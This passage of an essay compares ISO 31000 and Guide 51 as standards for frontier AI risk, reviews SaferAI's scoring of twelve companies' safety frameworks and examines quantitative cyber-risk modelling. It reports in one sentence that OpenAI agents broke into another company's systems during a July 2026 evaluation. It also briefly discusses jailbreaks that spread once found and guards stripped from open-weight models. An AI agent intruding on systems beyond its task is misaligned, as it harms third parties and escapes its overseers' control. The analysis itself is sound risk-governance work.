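Guide 51 is similarly strict. Its procedure ends with an instruction to reduce any intolerable risk until it is tolerable. ISO 31000 lets an organisation record a risk it cannot treat and keep it under review, but Guide 51 offers no such alternative. Read literally, Guide 51 would keep a product off the market if nobody could make its risk tolerable.

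### The order of risk reduction

Guide 51 also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. Designers should begin with inherently safe design, which removes or reduces a hazard. They should add guards and protective devices where design is not enough, and inform users about the remaining danger. This information must not replace the other two measures. The maker of a power saw would first look for a design that keeps hands away from the blade, then fit a guard, and only then print a warning. ISO/IEC puts design first because measures built into a product are likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail or be bypassed, and people may not follow instructions.

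Ziosi and colleagues adapt the ranking to AI by arranging measures according to whether they act on the training data, the model, the surrounding system, or wider society. Campos and colleagues had grouped measures by purpose but had not ranked them by how well they last.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data comes closest to inherently safe design, and it could let the developer rely much less on other safeguards. In the invented example used earlier, each attempt had a 2% chance of success, and the developer's safeguards had to stop 97.5% of attempts. If better filtering cut the chance of success to 0.2%, the safeguards would have to stop only about 75%.

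Whether filtering can achieve this depends on the danger. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that it can reliably keep a model from learning complex scientific and engineering subjects, but that it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering is also error-prone, costs money and handles the internet's many languages poorly. It probably works better against biological weapons than against hacking, since a model's ability to find flaws for repair can also be used for attacks. A user may also be able to give the model the documents that were filtered out.

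Measures that act on the model itself fit the ranking less well. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, or to forget dangerous knowledge, resembles a design measure because it changes the product, but attackers can often undo the change. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants carried out more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Under Guide 51, a filter outside the model is a guard, but it may hold up better than a refusal learned in training because the developer can update it as soon as somebody finds a way past it.

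So developers should follow the reasoning behind the order and rely most on the measures that are likely to keep working. They should test each measure instead of assuming that those closest to the model last longest. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that uneven control over what models learn casts doubt on choosing mitigations in advance by their expected effectiveness.

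Information for users is as weak a safeguard for models as it is for saws, and it is useless against a criminal who wants to cause harm. Documents describing a model's abilities and limits can still help businesses that build on it, or defenders preparing for attacks. Users can remove most guards from models with downloadable weights, so the developer may have little to rely on except the design.

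### Random failures and deliberate attacks

Borrowing from safety engineering also requires choosing methods that suit AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI researchers have borrowed methods meant for hardware. Mechanical parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails systematically, because a design mistake causes the same failure whenever certain conditions occur, until somebody corrects it. Khlaaf therefore considers fault trees unsuitable for AI, along with failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each component could fail. She recommends methods that look at the whole system, such as the US military's system safety standard.

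Her objection applies to parts of the SaferAI framework, which uses fault trees. It also shows how a figure such as "stops 99% of attempts" can mislead. If failures were random, an average of 0.2 of the criminals' 20 attempts would get past the safeguards. But once somebody finds a jailbreak that works, others can copy it, and all 20 attempts might get through, even if the developer's figure was accurate for the attacks it tested.

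Fault trees can handle this if analysts include the discovery and spread of a jailbreak as separate steps and estimate the probability of each from evidence about attackers. Analysts cannot assume a known failure rate for the safeguard, as they might for a valve. Campos and colleagues already rely on expert estimates for many of their steps, so Khlaaf's criticism is a stronger argument against careless use of their method than against the method itself.

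### Where general-purpose models fit neither kind of standard

A risk assessment under Guide 51 begins by identifying a product's likely users, intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker of an infusion pump can say which staff will operate it, on which patients and with which drugs. The developer of a general-purpose model can't produce a comparable list, because people use the same model to write poems, repair software and plan experiments.

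Khlaaf argued in 2023 that this made the risk of general models intractable to assess. Her solution comes from automated driving, where engineers specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to work properly. A developer might similarly assess its model as a programming assistant inside a bank, with specified users, data and tools. This would help prevent accidents there, but the developer would learn little about the risk from criminals, who have no reason to stay within the specified conditions.

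Guide 51 covers misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". Its examples are children, elderly people and people with disabilities, who might misunderstand a product or be unable to use it as intended. Criminal use of a hacking tool is also predictable, but designers will find the specific methods harder to anticipate than these users' mistakes, because criminals adapt to each safeguard. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are immature, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

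It is also harder to say whose product the model is. A hospital might use an assistant that a software company built by fine-tuning another company's model. The model's developer may expect the software company to test for medical errors, while the software company assumes the developer already has. International standards distinguish AI producers, providers and customers, but Google and Microsoft are both producers and providers, and the software company in this example is a customer that has changed the product. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to record who depends on whom and who is responsible for which checks. ISO 31000 has a small advantage here, because organisations following it should identify risks even when they do not control the sources.

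Changing objectives are a bigger problem for ISO 31000 than for Guide 51. ISO 31000 defines risk by reference to objectives, so a company that changes its goals also changes what counts as a risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a scientific breakthrough by an AI model could lead its developer to revise its goals, and that developers may not know enough at the outset to settle on fixed goals. They suggest that a set of first principles could keep a company from reacting to each surprise separately. Under Guide 51, injury and damage count as harm whatever the company's goals, though society's view of how much is tolerable may change.

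A fixed definition of harm also helps separate safety from success. Khlaaf objects to AI researchers who equate safety with alignment, which is the match between a system's behaviour and human goals and values. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt other people, so safety engineers examine what the system is meant to do as well as how it fails.

Product safety standards work less well when harm occurs before a product reaches the market. Guide 51 covers a product's whole life from design onward, but its passage on testing is mainly about warning people, such as laboratory staff, whom a test could endanger. It was not written for tests like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Developers also use their most capable models internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies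 may largely lack internal rules for deciding when to do so. They point to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and to nuclear reactor research as possible templates for such rules.

ISO 31000 applies to any activity, so it covers internal use without adjustment. Internal use may be the easiest case for both kinds of standard, because the developer knows who is using the model and for what. Ziosi and colleagues point out in their comparison that it is one of the few settings where the scope of a frontier model's use is well defined.

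### Adding up unlike risks

Limiting each risk separately does not limit the total risk. Suppose a developer faces five independent risks of catastrophe and holds each to 1% a year. The chance that at least one occurs in a year is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. If twelve developers each hold just one such risk to 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11.4%. If all twelve run all five risks at the limit, the public faces about a 45% chance of catastrophe each year, even though every developer has stayed within the limit.

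Twelve developers would each have to meet a limit of about 0.084%, or 1 in 1,200, to bring their total for one type of risk down to 1%.

Real risks are seldom independent. If a single event, such as the theft of a model, could set off all five catastrophes, the chance of at least one might stay close to 1%, but all five could happen together. However the risks are connected, five risks of 1% give a 1% to 5% chance of at least one catastrophe. Assuming independence therefore affects the likely number of catastrophes more than the upper limit on the chance of having any.

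Connections between risks can also make the individual estimates wrong. Suppose assessors put the annual chance of a biological attack at 1% with the developer's filters in place, but at 20% if thieves steal the model and run it without them. If the annual chance of theft is 10%, the overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. A team that assessed biology separately from security would have reported 1%. Ziosi and colleagues describe an attempt by Wisakanto and co-authors to adapt nuclear and aerospace methods to capture how AI risks build up and amplify one another, but such work is still at an early stage.

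Risks are harder to add together when they involve different kinds of harm. Campos and colleagues had this problem with dollars and deaths, and Ziosi and colleagues add discrimination, loss of privacy and erosion of trust, which are difficult to measure at all. A weighted sum is one established method, but it requires someone to choose the weights.

Another approach is to accept an increase in one risk if the organisation has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. This principle, "globally at least equivalent", is related to the French rail rule that compares new systems with old ones. A developer might let its biological risk rise from 1% to 1.5% after cutting its cyber risk from 1% to 0.3%. The total drops from about 2% to about 1.8%, but the added risk falls on people who might die in a pandemic, while the reduction benefits companies that hackers might have attacked.

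Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to rule out a model. A developer could adopt that rule and also limit the chance that at least one catastrophe on its list occurs. Doing both would prevent the trade above without putting a monetary value on lives. The drawback is that a $500 million cyberattack and a pandemic would each count as one catastrophe.

ISO 31000 is more useful than Guide 51 on this subject because it includes guidance on deciding in advance how to account for combinations and sequences of risks. Guide 51's procedure covers hazards one at a time, with a warning to designers not to create one intolerable risk while reducing another. Neither helps much with the twelve developers, because ISO 31000 guides a single organisation and standards based on Guide 51 usually cover a single type of product. Dividing a limit among competitors would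 require somebody with authority over all of them.

### Tailoring ISO 31000

Supporters of ISO 31000 can reply that ISO expects organisations to tailor it. If a developer makes public safety one of its objectives, harm to the public becomes an effect on those objectives. Insurance would then no longer be an adequate treatment for that harm, because it would not help protect people. ISO 31000 also states that the reasons for a treatment should go beyond economics and take account of the organisation's obligations and stakeholders' views. On this reading, Guide 51 is one way to fill in the details that ISO 31000 leaves to its users, and the guide's bibliography lists ISO 31000.

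This is a good answer to the charge that ISO 31000 prevents a developer from putting the public first, but a weaker answer to the charge that it doesn't require one to. Public safety would be one objective among several, and an organisation chooses treatments by balancing their benefits for its objectives against their costs and disadvantages. A developer could sincerely adopt public safety as an objective and still decide that a lead over its competitors mattered more.

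To rule that out, the developer would have to rank public safety above its other objectives and promise not to share, retain or increase any risk to the public that exceeds its limit. ISO 31000 permits both steps, and a developer that took them would have adopted most of what Ziosi and colleagues want from Guide 51. If the developer took neither, an auditor using ISO 31000 as a benchmark would have little basis for objecting when it insured itself against a catastrophe, recorded the remaining risk and released the model.

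## What twelve published safety frameworks lack by risk management standards

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checks twelve companies' safety frameworks for an explicit risk tolerance, measurable thresholds for safeguards, a firm halt rule and other elements of risk management. These companies had kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework, while six other signatories had not. The study comes from SaferAI, and its four authors include Campos and Papadatos, whose risk management framework from earlier that year supplied the criteria.

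The 65 criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Every company received a score on each criterion, for a total of 780 scores. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the practice, 50% if it covers the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% only for an exemplary version. Firm promises score higher than statements about what a company "may" do. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The researchers published the reasons for every score.

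Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, as they stood in October 2025. SaferAI's 2024 ratings also counted research papers and the documents that accompany new models. Including these favoured large companies that publish a lot.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a tolerance | Halt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 7% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% | 50% |
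| G42 | 24% | 18% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 4% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 7% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 7% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 3% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 9% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 39% | 23% | 50% |

The median overall score is 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would reach 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting each other's best practices. This would help least with risk analysis and evaluation, where those practices combined score only 39%, and would hardly help with setting a risk tolerance.

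Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet, whereas companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. A lack of methods would explain why a company might be unable to show that it is within a tolerance, but not why none has written one down, since that doesn't require a new method, only a decision.

### Severity without probability

None of the twelve companies gives a probability for the worst harm it would accept. Meta, OpenAI and xAI score highest on risk tolerance because they describe that harm more fully than the others.

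OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for malicious use is an attack that kills more than 100 people or does over $1 billion of damage, whether the attackers use weapons of mass destruction or hack critical infrastructure as an act of terrorism. Both definitions specify how bad an outcome must be, but not the maximum acceptable probability. A company that accepted a 1 in 10 annual chance of such a disaster could publish the same definition as one that accepted 1 in a million.

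The definitions also don't show which company is more cautious. xAI could be less cautious than OpenAI even though the financial damage in its definition is at least a hundred times smaller. If xAI accepted a 10% annual chance of a $1 billion loss and OpenAI a 0.01% annual chance of a $200 billion loss, the expected loss would be $100 million a year for xAI and $20 million for OpenAI.

Meta scored 22% for listing "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Taken literally, this list implies a tolerance of zero, which no developer of a powerful model can guarantee to meet. Google called its thresholds for misalignment exploratory and wrote that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". xAI set no tolerance for loss of control.

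No company documents how it arrived at its risk tolerance. Eleven of the twelve scored zero on consulting the public or regulators, and Google scored 10% for mentioning outside research and information from industry forums. All twelve scored zero on explaining why they might accept more risk than other dangerous industries do.

The marking scheme accounts for part of these low scores. Three equally weighted criteria make up 80% of the tolerance score: describing the tolerance in words, attaching probabilities, and expressing it entirely in numbers. A company with a perfect description and no numbers would get about 27%, plus up to 20% for documenting how it chose its tolerance. ISO 31000 accepts criteria stated in words, so an auditor using that guideline could rate Meta much higher than Stelling and colleagues did.

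Two companies near the bottom of the table come closer to ordinary risk analysis than the leaders. Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, rates the likelihood and severity of harms on a scale from low to very high. NVIDIA multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability. Both still received only 3% for tolerance, since rating a risk doesn't establish which ratings are too high. A common set of criteria may also suit these companies less well because, as METR points out, their frameworks emphasise risks in particular areas of use and do not focus solely on catastrophes.

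### Safeguards without measurable limits

To stay within a risk tolerance, a developer needs to know how well its safeguards must work. Stelling and colleagues looked for numerical limits on deployment safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and scored no company above 10% on this criterion. Of the qualitative aims, OpenAI's came closest, covering resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use and restricting access to vetted users. Meta aimed to reduce risk to "moderate levels", which it did not define.

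Scores for security were somewhat higher, because developers can use an existing scale. Google received 50% for numerical limits on security after linking its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels. Some companies also set numerical thresholds for capabilities. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is one generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

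The Future of Life Institute's 2025 review of the same policies recorded an apparent exception to the lack of numerical safeguard limits. xAI's framework requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also sets a very lenient limit on dishonesty, requiring only that models be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether they lie under pressure. Stelling and colleagues nevertheless gave xAI zero for numerical limits on safeguards. Their criterion requires a limit that matches a particular level of danger, and the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied its figures to any threat scenario or specific safeguard.

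In the invented example of 20 attempted cyberattacks a year, if safeguards let 1 in 20 attempts through and each of those has a 2% chance of success, the annual risk is about 2%. If a more capable model raises the chance of success to 5%, the annual risk rises to nearly 5% even though the company still meets its limit. To keep the risk steady, the company would have to tighten the limit as its models improved.

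Companies also need to show that their limits are strict enough. Google again scored highest, with 50%, for explaining how the theft of a very capable model could help an attacker and why this called for stronger security. OpenAI received 25% for saying it would use threat modelling to judge its safeguards, but it gave few details. No company showed in advance that its combination of thresholds and safeguards would keep the remaining risk acceptable.

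They could hardly have done so without first stating what was acceptable. The criteria for setting a tolerance and for showing that risk stays within it carry nearly half the weight in risk analysis and evaluation. One omission therefore accounts for much of the low scoring in this group, which makes the industry's failings look more numerous than they are.

The halt rules were weak even at the four companies that scored 50%. OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause training but used looser wording about deployment. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Meta's rule applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so it might not apply if a competitor's model could already do the same damage.

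### Promises that became weaker

Two companies, including xAI, revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the August version, xAI "may" notify law enforcement and no longer commits to the outside tests. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the ones for hacking, and the August version left them out.

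Google made its thresholds less precise in September 2025. Version 2.0 of its framework had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, but version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Google also merged two hacking thresholds with numerical benchmarks into one more general definition. It had previously promised to update its safety arguments after further testing, but now wrote that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Version 3.0 also let Google justify releasing a model by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models.

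ISO 31000 allows organisations to amend their criteria, and a company may have good reasons to change a threshold. It could also improve its internal practice while publishing a vaguer policy. But neither company clearly explained these changes, so outsiders could not tell whether they were corrections or weaker commitments. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but explained why at length, which let people dispute its reasons.

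### How much the scores can prove

The criteria come from SaferAI's own proposal, so a low score shows that a company's policy lacks some of what that proposal recommends. The score can't show whether adding it would make anyone safer, and Stelling and colleagues did not compare scores with accidents, successful attacks or any other measure of harm.

SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that ranks third. G42 scores only one point above the median for risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the study that matters most for risk tolerance, so any advantage from SaferAI's help does not show up there. Its high rank is due more to governance.

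A published framework is an imperfect guide to how a company behaves. xAI had promised to share its test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. A company can also score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model, while a cautious company with a short policy would score badly.

Careful readers of the same document can disagree. The Future of Life Institute wrote that Meta's framework had no safeguard limits corresponding to its risk indicators. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for its written security limits, which include restricting access to a small number of experts at the most dangerous level. Because of such disagreements, small differences in the ranking mean little. Raising one company's score for its halt rule from 25% to 50% adds about 0.8 points to its overall score, and Meta leads Google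 by only one point.

Other indexes put Google ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. They attribute the difference in rankings to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta promises more on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, while Google's wording leaves it more discretion. The other indexes also count safety research and companies' published documents about their models.

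A year earlier, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from GovAI, had proposed another way to grade frameworks, with a grade from A to F on each of seven criteria. The criteria include how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it, how difficult the commitments are to meet, and how likely the company is to comply. These are harder to judge than whether a document contains a particular promise, and Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders may be inconsistent. But they matter for Anthropic's halt rule, which scored 50% in the SaferAI study and which Anthropic abandoned before it was seriously tested.

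### What changed in 2026

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) the same month, with grades from seven outside experts for nine companies, based on evidence up to 3 June. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The experts chose their own grades but used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so their agreement with SaferAI about the main gaps is not independent confirmation. Z.ai and Alibaba had no framework but each received a D−, partly because they had dedicated safety teams.

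Anthropic's B− is not necessarily a better result than 34%, because the scales are not comparable. Experts on the panel could each weight the indicators as they chose, while Stelling and colleagues used fixed weights and a standard drawn from industries with decades of experience.

The finding on tolerance still holds for the two highest-ranked companies. Anthropic's 2026 policy sets no numerical limit on risk, and OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the framework that the SaferAI study scored. The Future of Life Institute found that thresholds across the industry were still rarely quantitative. It recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google and Meta make theirs measurable.

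The scores for halt rules are out of date, and the 50% scores for Anthropic and Meta are probably now too high. Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause, a promise that GovAI traces to the company's first policy. The Future of Life Institute reported that Google and Meta had also retreated from commitments to pause, and that OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. However, Anthropic's Risk Reports now disclose more about the risk that remains after safeguards than the policy in the study required.

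Stelling and colleagues criticized OpenAI for describing its security measures for High models in detail but not those for Critical models. OpenAI had still not settled the Critical measures when GPT-6 Astra approached that level in August 2026, so it had to decide on them while it was already developing the model.

### Changing decisions or only disclosing them

Safety frameworks already follow much the same steps as ISO 31000, so the missing elements matter in practice if adding them would lead a developer to strengthen a safeguard or hold back a model.

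A written tolerance could do either, depending on where the developer set it. In the invented example, releasing the 70-point model with safeguards that stop 97.5% of attempts carried an annual risk of about 2.5%. If the developer set a tolerance of 3%, it could release the model as planned. People outside the company could then object to the figure, and a later model might exceed it, but the tolerance would not make this release any safer. With a tolerance of 1%, the developer would have to improve its safeguards to stop about 99% of attempts or delay the release.

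Publishing the reasons for a tolerance, or the estimated probability of each threat, mainly helps outsiders check a decision. ISO 31000 asks organisations to record and report their risk management but does not require them to publish all of it. Stelling and colleagues expect more disclosure because they think regulators and the public may want to use safety frameworks to hold companies to account. They accept that vaguer policies may be adequate if the frameworks are meant to help companies learn.

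Monitoring the outside world would be a substantive change to the frameworks. Under ISO 31000, organisations should take account of their external context, yet ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking it. They test what their models can do but do not commit to watching for changes such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that noticed a tenfold rise in attacks could strengthen its safeguards before releasing another model, but a policy based only on capabilities would give it no reason to.

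The frameworks are weakest at looking for risks that nobody has listed. No company scored above 10% for this, although risk identification is one of the basic steps in ISO 31000. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework included a team effort to find and add new categories of risk "as they emerge", but the current version does not. Even a precise tolerance for cyberattacks would not alert a developer to an unfamiliar danger. Developers could start looking for unlisted risks now, without agreeing on a tolerance or estimating any probabilities.

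## Whether AI risks can be estimated well enough to apply a tolerance

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can estimate AI risks well enough to compare them with a tolerance, and much of the dispute between the rival approaches depends on the answer. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents one of the first systematic attempts to estimate them, SaferAI's set of nine cyberattack models.

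### How to build a quantitative risk model

A companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explains the method. Analysts choose a scenario, such as a criminal gang using ransomware against small companies, and split it into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. The chance of success is itself calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network and gaining wider access, because failure at any step ends the attack.

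The analysts first estimate every factor for attackers who don't use AI. Then they choose key risk indicators (KRIs), such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score.

In an invented example, 50 gangs each make ten attempts a year. An attempt has three steps, with a 40%, 50% and 25% chance of success, so 5% of attempts succeed. If each success costs the victim $2 million, the expected damage is $50 million a year. Experts judge that an AI model would raise the number of gangs to 60, the attempts to 12 each, the three chances to 50%, 60% and 40%, and the damage per success to $2.2 million. The expected damage would then be about $190 million a year, nearly four times as much, although no single estimate rises by more than 60%.

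Errors multiply in the same way, so experts give a lowest and highest plausible value for each factor as well as a best guess. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a range of totals, some more likely than others. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces a pessimistic total.

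### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

The nine scenarios range from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of electricity networks. Murray and colleagues favoured common types of attack and left out any that seemed unrealistic or in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. The scenarios therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI helps with cyberattacks in general.

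The estimates without AI combined figures from police forces, security companies and the press, and an expert reviewed each model. The two key risk indicators, chosen from more than 20 benchmarks, were Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which matters for phishing.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. These experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Each made about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and revised them. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, that scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked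 its answers for implausible values.

The best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for fraud by amateurs. A hypothetical AI model able to complete every task in both benchmarks raised it further. No single factor accounted for the increases across all the scenarios.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might hinder or mislead attackers. But Claude's ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones, which lowered the averages, so part of the fall probably comes from the shape of the ranges rather than from any effect of AI on attacks.

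The estimates for "current" AI are now out of date. When they were made, the best models could complete about 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The hypothetical case is probably closer to today's AI, given what GPT-6 Astra can do. Once a model can complete every task, a more capable successor gets the same score and therefore the same risk estimate. The developer then needs harder tests and new expert estimates.

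### How far the experts disagreed

Both the human experts and Claude made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. Nobody knows whose estimates were more accurate. If Claude's were too low here, they may also have been too low in the eight scenarios that relied on Claude alone.

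The human experts also disagreed with each other, especially about quantities, and they disagreed more about more capable AI models. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. Some did and others hardly did, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

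The human estimates also had a long upper tail. More than three quarters of the simulated totals were below the average, because a few extreme ones pulled it up. A developer that limited its expected loss would rely heavily on those extreme cases, which people find hardest to judge.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Even if the figures were accurate, a developer could not compare them directly with its tolerance, because they are estimates for scenarios in which every attacker has full access to AI. The developer would still have to work out how much of the damage was due to its own model and how much its safeguards would prevent. The risk models also leave out improvements by defenders and new types of attack.

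A commenter on SaferAI's summary questioned whether splitting the problem into steps helps at all. The commenter suspected that experts would do better if analysts described the AI model and asked directly for the likely annual damage. The experts could then allow for effects that are left out when the estimates for each step are multiplied, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers or heavy losses leading companies to improve their defences.

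SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. The commenter made the strong objection that if experts agree on the steps but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a model built by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI conceded that combining the answers might cancel the benefit of asking narrow questions, and said it hoped to compare both methods. It had also not yet checked its models against real incidents.

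### Broad bands instead of precise probabilities

Some researchers accept less precision to cover more dangers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which assessors work through a long list of an AI system's abilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, such as internet access. They imagine each one at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and trace how it could lead to harm. They then place the harm in one of six severity bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and its likelihood in a broad band of odds.

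Assessors have to record their assumptions and evidence. If team members' estimates differ widely, they compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than a precise answer about a narrow danger. Their tool was still in early user testing when they published, so they couldn't yet show how reliable assessors' estimates are.

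Broad bands reflect uncertainty more accurately, but they don't remove it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the framework multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse leads to harm. If assessors can only narrow each probability to a tenfold range, the highest possible result is 1,000 times the lowest. Even a single band from 0.3% to 3% is too wide to show whether a developer meets a 1% tolerance, although it would show that the developer was far above a 0.01% tolerance.

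### What nuclear engineers had

SaferAI compares its work to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first systematic use of probabilities to assess nuclear reactors. Regulators had argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a core meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue that a severe accident was very unlikely. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor, led the effort to work out how unlikely it was. No such accident had happened, so his team calculated the probabilities of the chains of component failures that could cause one, as Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* recounts.

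The first results were contested, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island that same year, caused by a combination of equipment failures and human errors, supported this finding, even though the study's probabilities were in doubt.

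Rasmussen's team had never seen the whole accident, but it could study the plant's parts. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates and then trace, from the plant's design, how one failure leads to another. AI developers can't break a model down in this way, because it comes from training rather than from a design with separate components. A model's behaviour can also change with further training, and attackers look for new ways to make it fail. In a cyberattack, the closest equivalent to parts is the steps of the attack. There are records for some of these steps, but almost none of how much AI improves each one.

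*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert estimates. Relying on experts therefore does not in itself show that AI risk estimates are worse, but nuclear experts can check many of their judgements against decades of plant operation.

Nuclear regulators also don't rely on probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues describe a second kind of analysis, in which a plant must survive certain severe accidents however unlikely they are. For a sudden loss of coolant, engineers assume that the most important remaining safety system fails as well, and must show that the core would still be safe. Aviation rules similarly require that an aircraft be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off.

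When the US Navy certifies that a submarine will stay watertight, it accepts only evidence that others can verify, such as measurements and tests, which excludes probabilistic estimates. Engineers use probabilities to improve designs for new technology with little track record, such as lithium-ion batteries. Frontier AI has even less of a track record, so the Navy's practice suggests using risk estimates to improve safeguards but not to prove that a model is safe.

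### How uncertainty changes the required safeguards

In the invented example from the case for an explicit tolerance, a 2% chance of success meant that safeguards had to stop 97.5% of attempts. Suppose experts say the chance could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, while the developer still expects 20 attempts a year and accepts a 1% annual risk. At 0.2%, its safeguards need to stop only about 75% of attempts (letting through one in four), but at 20% they need to stop 99.75% (letting through one in 400).

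| Share of attempts stopped | Annual risk if the chance is 0.2% | Annual risk if it is 2% | Annual risk if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 18% | 88% |
| 75% | 1% | 9.5% | 64% |
| 97.5% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 99.75% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Even this wide range is enough to decide some cases. Safeguards that stop less than 75% of attempts exceed the limit whichever figure is right, and safeguards that stop at least 99.75% meet it. Between those two levels, the decision depends on the true figure, which is unknown.

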